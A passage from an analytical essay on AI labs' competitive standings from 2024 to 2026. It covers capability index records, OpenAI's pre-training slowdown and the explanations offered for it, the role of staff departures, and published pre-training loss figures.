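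That earlier calculation did not include GPT-5.2 Pro. "Pro" versions use more computing power for each answer and cost more, so counting them favours a company that sells one. Leaving them out does not change the 39 days in the newer data, but it makes OpenAI's position in December much weaker, because the ordinary GPT-5.2 scored 153.31, only a quarter of a point above Gemini 3 Pro.

The index compares released models, and the companies might have ranked differently if it had included unreleased ones. OpenAI had published results for o3 in December 2024, so it had a version of its next record-setting model before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google may also have had stronger unreleased models.

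The leads were also short. Since September 2024 the record score has risen by about 14 points a year, so Gemini 3 Pro's lead of 2.77 points over GPT-5 Pro equals about ten weeks of progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues, who developed the method behind the index, likewise wrote in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that the leading laboratories were probably only a few months apart.

### Ordinary models and the arrival of GPT-5

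OpenAI looks much weaker without its reasoning models. Among non-reasoning models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the ECI record on 20 June 2024, and models from Google and Anthropic held it for 252 days, until OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. The three versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released between May and November 2024 barely improved on the index, rising from 128.80 to 129.36. GPT-4.5 reached 137.63, but the reasoning model o1 had already scored five points higher.

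OpenAI's lead therefore depended on its reasoning models, while its other models had fallen behind. This is the best support in the rankings for the view that something had gone wrong at the company, and it fits reports of trouble with pre-training. But the gap opened only five weeks after Sutskever resigned and before Schulman or Murati left, too early for their departures to have caused it.

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, later than many in the industry had expected. Goldman (2025), in *Will GPT-5 let OpenAI break away from the pack?*, asked that day whether it could make OpenAI the undisputed leader again, and for how long. OpenAI was already ahead on the ECI. GPT-5 scored about two and a half points higher than o3-pro and stayed ahead of every rival's model until Gemini 3 Pro came out 103 days later.

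GPT-5 did not pull far ahead of other leading models, however. Its score almost exactly matched Epoch's trend line for record-setting reasoning models, which stands at 150.07 on the day GPT-5 was released. Epoch drew the line later and included GPT-5 in the data, so some agreement is unsurprising. Still, people who expected a leap had reason to be disappointed, although GPT-5 scored nearly 24 points above the original GPT-4.

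### Coding ability and number of users

People who thought Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI often pointed to coding. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a specialised model may score low overall despite being very capable in its field. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their general scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but worse than predicted on a test that involved images.

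The evaluation organisation METR estimates the length of software task that a model has a 50 percent chance of finishing, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In the METR results that Epoch published with its earlier index data, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reached 289 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released five days earlier, reached 162. But on the ECI, Opus 4.5 was practically level with GPT-5.

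By this measure, OpenAI was first for 302 of the same 475 days, or 64 percent, compared with 92 percent on the ECI. Anthropic led for most of the remaining time. But the estimates are very uncertain, with a range for Opus 4.5 of 109 minutes to more than 20 hours. The data also don't include Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2.

Defenders of OpenAI could instead cite the rapid growth of its business. Goldman reported that ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, up from 500 million across all of OpenAI's products in late March. The company's annualised revenue had doubled since January to $12 billion. This growth doesn't show that OpenAI's models were better, since people may choose ChatGPT because they know it or already have an account.

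### The standing in late 2026

OpenAI kept the ECI record for 180 days after it released GPT-5.2 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the record on 9 June 2026, the first Anthropic model to do so since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ProPakistani reported. It scored 162.48, only slightly above GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.71. No model had passed Fable 5 in Epoch's data by 1 September.

The Intelligence Index, which the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from benchmark results, put Anthropic further ahead that June. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 60, although customers could not use it at the time. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 and GPT-5.5 scored 55 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), whereas the ECI ranks GPT-5.5 above Opus 4.8. In July, OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol scored within one point of Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index and cost $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5.

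By early September, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a newer model. Artificial Analysis first ranked Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra on its index. It then updated one of the index's tests and added another on automating office work, after which the two models tied at 53. Because of these changes, Fable 5's score fell from 60 in June to 50, so scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. GPT-6 Astra also tied with Fable 5.1 on the firm's coding index, at about 60 percent of the cost per task, so Anthropic no longer had a clear advantage in coding.

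Google ranked behind several smaller companies in early September but returned to the top three at the end of the month with Gemini 4 Argon. In November, its Gemini 4 Neon came third on the index, behind Claude Fable 5.2 in first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in second, according to the firm's article *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

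## OpenAI's pre-training trouble and the competing explanations

The evidence that OpenAI fell behind is strongest for pre-training. Its ordinary models had stopped improving on the ECI by mid-2024, and that autumn its staff told reporters that the next large model was disappointing. Analysts have since offered several explanations, most of which don't involve the people who left.

### Orion and GPT-4.5

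In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI was changing its strategy because its GPT models were improving more slowly. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, Orion improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Orion was reportedly better at language tasks but not reliably better at programming, and it might cost more to run. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5.

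OpenAI's researchers partly blamed a shortage of good training text, since developers had already used most of what was public. In response, the company set up a "Foundations Team" under Nick Ryder. It also turned to synthetic data, training material written by other AI models. OpenAI had already trained Orion partly on output from GPT-4 and o1, and one employee worried that Orion would come to resemble those models.

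A month later, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) at SemiAnalysis disputed in *Scaling Laws* that Orion was a failure and complained about "noisy leaks" from the laboratories. They described a similar case at Anthropic, which had never released its large model Claude 3.5 Opus. By their account, the model had trained well but was too expensive to be worth selling, so Anthropic used it to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge that model's answers.

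OpenAI's difficulties continued into 2025. Citing two people who worked on o3, The Information reported in *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5* that the model's impressive test results from December 2024 had largely vanished when researchers turned it into a version that could chat with customers. The reporters took OpenAI's troubles as a sign of slowing progress across the industry, and wrote that researchers expected reinforcement learning to help.

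### What SemiAnalysis claimed about GPT-4o

Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) made the best-known claim about OpenAI's pre-training on 28 November 2025, ten days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. They wrote in *TPUv7* that GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, was the last frontier model that OpenAI's top researchers had both pre-trained successfully at full size and "broadly deployed".

People who repeated the claim often dropped the words about deployment, which turned it into the much stronger claim that OpenAI had failed to pre-train any large model for 18 months. GPT-4.5 shows that this version is wrong. OpenAI finished training it and released it, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that it very likely took more computing power to train than GPT-5 did. The original claim is still defensible, because SemiAnalysis could reasonably decide that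 GPT-4.5 was neither a frontier model nor broadly deployed. GPT-4.5 scored below o1 on the ECI when it came out, and OpenAI built its next flagship on a smaller model.

### Scarce data and a slower industry

The Information attributed the trouble to a shortage of good data and said the whole industry was slowing down. To use more computing power well, a developer has to enlarge the model and its training data together. If the data grow too slowly, the bigger model tends to memorise its training text and gets worse at handling anything new. Patel and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that developers had exhausted textbooks and documentation, and most of the remaining text was lower quality.

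If every laboratory faced the same obstacle, the departures did not cause OpenAI's slowdown. Some evidence from 2024 supported a shared obstacle. The Information reported that Google was also making changes, and The Decoder cited a report that Gemini 2.0 was missing Google's internal targets. But by November 2025 Google had trained Gemini 3. A common slowdown can explain why OpenAI's progress stalled in 2024, but not why Google recovered sooner.

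Unequal access to data might explain the difference. Patel and colleagues thought the shortage mattered less to the largest companies, some of which had huge collections of their own. They noted that every day people upload 720,000 hours of video to YouTube, which Google owns. But they also thought laboratories had barely begun to consider training on so much video.

### A choice to spend on post-training

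Epoch AI saw a deliberate choice. Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much computing power for pre-training as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training a much better investment. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now do as well with $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training.

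OpenAI might have done better still by applying the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have time. Experiments on a large model are slow and expensive, and suitable training problems take a while to collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023.

Epoch AI relied on outside estimates, but other companies' behaviour fits its account. Most leading models from the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took less than three times as much computing power to train as GPT-4. However, Epoch AI says in a footnote to the same article that GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5. If so, OpenAI chose to turn to post-training partly because a large and expensive pre-training run had produced disappointing results.

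### Google's chips

*TPUv7* used the comparison with OpenAI to support an argument about hardware. Patel and colleagues credited Google's success to its TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself, and wrote that pre-training a leading model was still the hardest job for any AI hardware. They estimated that Google's newest chip cost it about 44 percent less to own and run than Nvidia's comparable system. A company with cheaper computing power can afford more experiments and larger training runs.

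But Google had also trained every earlier version of Gemini on TPUs, as Patel and colleagues acknowledged. It had the same advantage when its models trailed OpenAI's, so the chips alone can't explain why the order changed in late 2025. Enormous training runs may not be essential either. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models had each used fewer than 10^26 calculations in training, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included models that had advanced the state of the art. He said outsiders tended to overestimate how much computing power Anthropic's models needed.

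### A misjudged market

The Wall Street Journal blamed OpenAI's leaders for misreading the market, in an account that 凤凰网科技's *领先优势丧失、上市蒙阴影，OpenAI如何被Anthropic反超？* (2026) summarised that August. Altman had bet on ChatGPT subscriptions, but the success of Anthropic's Claude Code showed there was more money in selling tools to software developers and their employers.

OpenAI had an early advantage because its reasoning models suited programming. But its researchers had trained them to excel at the kind of problems set in high-school competitions. Anthropic aimed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at real business tasks. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, then attracted fewer users than executives had hoped. The executives were busy resisting Meta's attempts to hire their staff and repairing relations with Microsoft, and they spent scarce computing power on projects such as the video generator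 Sora.

This is a good explanation of how Anthropic got ahead in coding and then in revenue growth, but it has little to do with pre-training. The early mistake also came before Murati, McGrew and Zoph left. In July 2026, Altman wrote that the past 12 months had not been OpenAI's best and that this was mainly his responsibility.

### Lost staff, and staff who left because of the strategy

The 2024 departures hardly figure in any of these explanations. The Decoder's summary of the Orion report names the head of the new team but nobody who had left. Epoch AI's article does not discuss staff losses, and SemiAnalysis blamed data, costs and hardware for the obstacles to pre-training. The Wall Street Journal's account covers Meta's recruiting in 2025 and Simo's exit in 2026, but not the people who left in 2024. This is only weak evidence that the departures did no harm, because reporters who learn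 that a training run went badly can't easily find out what someone who had left would have done differently.

The timing is more informative. By November 2024, OpenAI's staff had seen enough of Orion to be disappointed. Murati, McGrew and Zoph had been gone for only about two months, and Radford was still there, so OpenAI must have made many of the important decisions about Orion while all four were at the company. Sutskever's absence is harder to rule out as a cause, because he had withdrawn from view a year earlier.

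The o3 setback is the one the departures could best explain, since it arose in post-training, which Zoph had reportedly run until September 2024. However, The Information did not suggest a connection, and o3 still set an ECI record when OpenAI released it in April 2025.

OpenAI's difficulties may also have driven people out. In the Financial Times article *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, Criddle (2026) reported that researchers had to apply to top executives for computing power, and that those who did not work on language models were often refused or got too little to test their ideas. The pressure had grown in December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT. Google's Gemini 3 had just beaten OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks, and Claude was getting much better at writing code.

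Of the three people Criddle named, only Tworek clearly left because he could not get resources. Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested that his team's research was becoming promotion for the company. People familiar with Andrea Vallone's exit said she had an "impossible" task, which was to protect the mental health of users who grew attached to ChatGPT. All three left in 2025 or 2026, so their reasons can't explain why Sutskever or Murati left in 2024.

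This kind of departure also should not have weakened pre-training, because the complaint was that language models were getting the resources. Some of Criddle's sources said the Sora team felt neglected, whereas the Wall Street Journal counted Sora among the projects that had wasted computing power. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI cut Sora's share during 2025.

### OpenAI's record of its own pre-training

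Outsiders had to rely on leaks and estimates until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist released measurements of its models before post-training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wanted laboratories to use the measure for shared safety standards and accepted that it would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

The measure is pre-training loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. The model works through a text, and at each point it assigns a probability, p, to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average, over all N tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

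loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower loss means better prediction. A loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.904), or 40.5 percent, for the correct token, and a loss of 0.876 corresponds to 41.6 percent.

The figures below for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The others come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), which also gives each model's score on Anthropic's capability index.

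| Model | Release | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 0.902 | 149 |

The loss barely changed between GPT-4o and o3, while the capability score rose by 22 points. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, TheZvi (2026) saw little difference in pre-training even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. OpenAI regained the ECI record in December 2025 with a model whose pre-training had hardly improved on GPT-4's.

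GPT-4.5 was the exception. Its loss was 0.034 below GPT-4's, less than half the 0.08 drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which fits the reports of small gains. But it predicted text better than any earlier OpenAI model in the table, which supports Raschka's view that pre-training never plateaued and that attention shifted elsewhere. By TheZvi's reading, OpenAI did not match GPT-4.5's loss in its main line of models until GPT-5.5, more than a year later.

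These numbers are evidence against the departures being the original cause. The loss fell by only about 0.006 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced the day before Sutskever left, so the flat period began while nearly all the senior researchers were still at the company.

OpenAI's pre-training trouble ended in early 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of 13 OpenAI models for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. SemiAnalysis had noticed the change by July, when it told clients that OpenAI had "overcome their pre-training issues" and was working on a much larger model code-named Doug. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) published that note in August. OpenAI's figures support this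 account. The company recovered under Pachocki, without Sutskever, Murati, McGrew or Radford, though it might have recovered sooner with them.

The record has weaknesses. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, so a model trained on more code could score better without being better at predicting other text. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement, though TheZvi doubted that it was. GPT-4o also splits text into longer tokens than GPT-4 did, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If Pachocki's figures do not correct for this, they understate GPT-4o's improvement over GPT-4.

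Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised Pachocki's openness but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, partly because it doesn't measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Each company tests its models on its own code, so only the slopes of the curves can be compared, as oaoage explained. The figures therefore can't show which company was better at pre-training in 2024 or 2025.

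The figures do show that OpenAI was not the only laboratory to improve its models without better pre-training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its update (often called 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. Anthropic was hiring OpenAI's researchers in those months, so a flat loss is not by itself a sign that a laboratory has lost its best people. Google, whose pre-training SemiAnalysis had praised, has not published comparable figures, and TheZvi called on it to do so.

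### The same argument about Google

In August 2026 SemiAnalysis used departures to predict decline at another company, Google. Google had just announced that Demis Hassabis would no longer run Google DeepMind day to day, and that Jeff Dean and three other senior researchers were leaving to found a startup. Kan and colleagues wrote that DeepMind was no longer a leading laboratory. They had told clients so months earlier, citing many departures from its reinforcement learning teams and poor allocation of computing power. By their count, Gemini then ranked eighth or ninth, and they put Google's chance of regaining the lead at zero.

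Google regained the lead within 12 weeks, when Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index on 28 October, although only selected users had access to the model. Anthropic was back in first place in November. The forecast was wrong about what Google could still build. The departures could still affect later models, however, because Google may have done much of the work on Gemini 4 before the last of these people left.

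Even in August, Kan and colleagues blamed Google's slow, bureaucratic and timid culture more than the loss of individuals such as Dean or Shazeer. They also criticised Google for selling so many of its chips to competitors, with more than a fifth of planned TPU shipments through 2027 going directly to Anthropic. One of their examples of Google's brain drain was a researcher known as Tibo, who moved to OpenAI in July 2024 after nine years at Google and went on to run Codex. Lists of the people OpenAI lost that year leave out arrivals like his.
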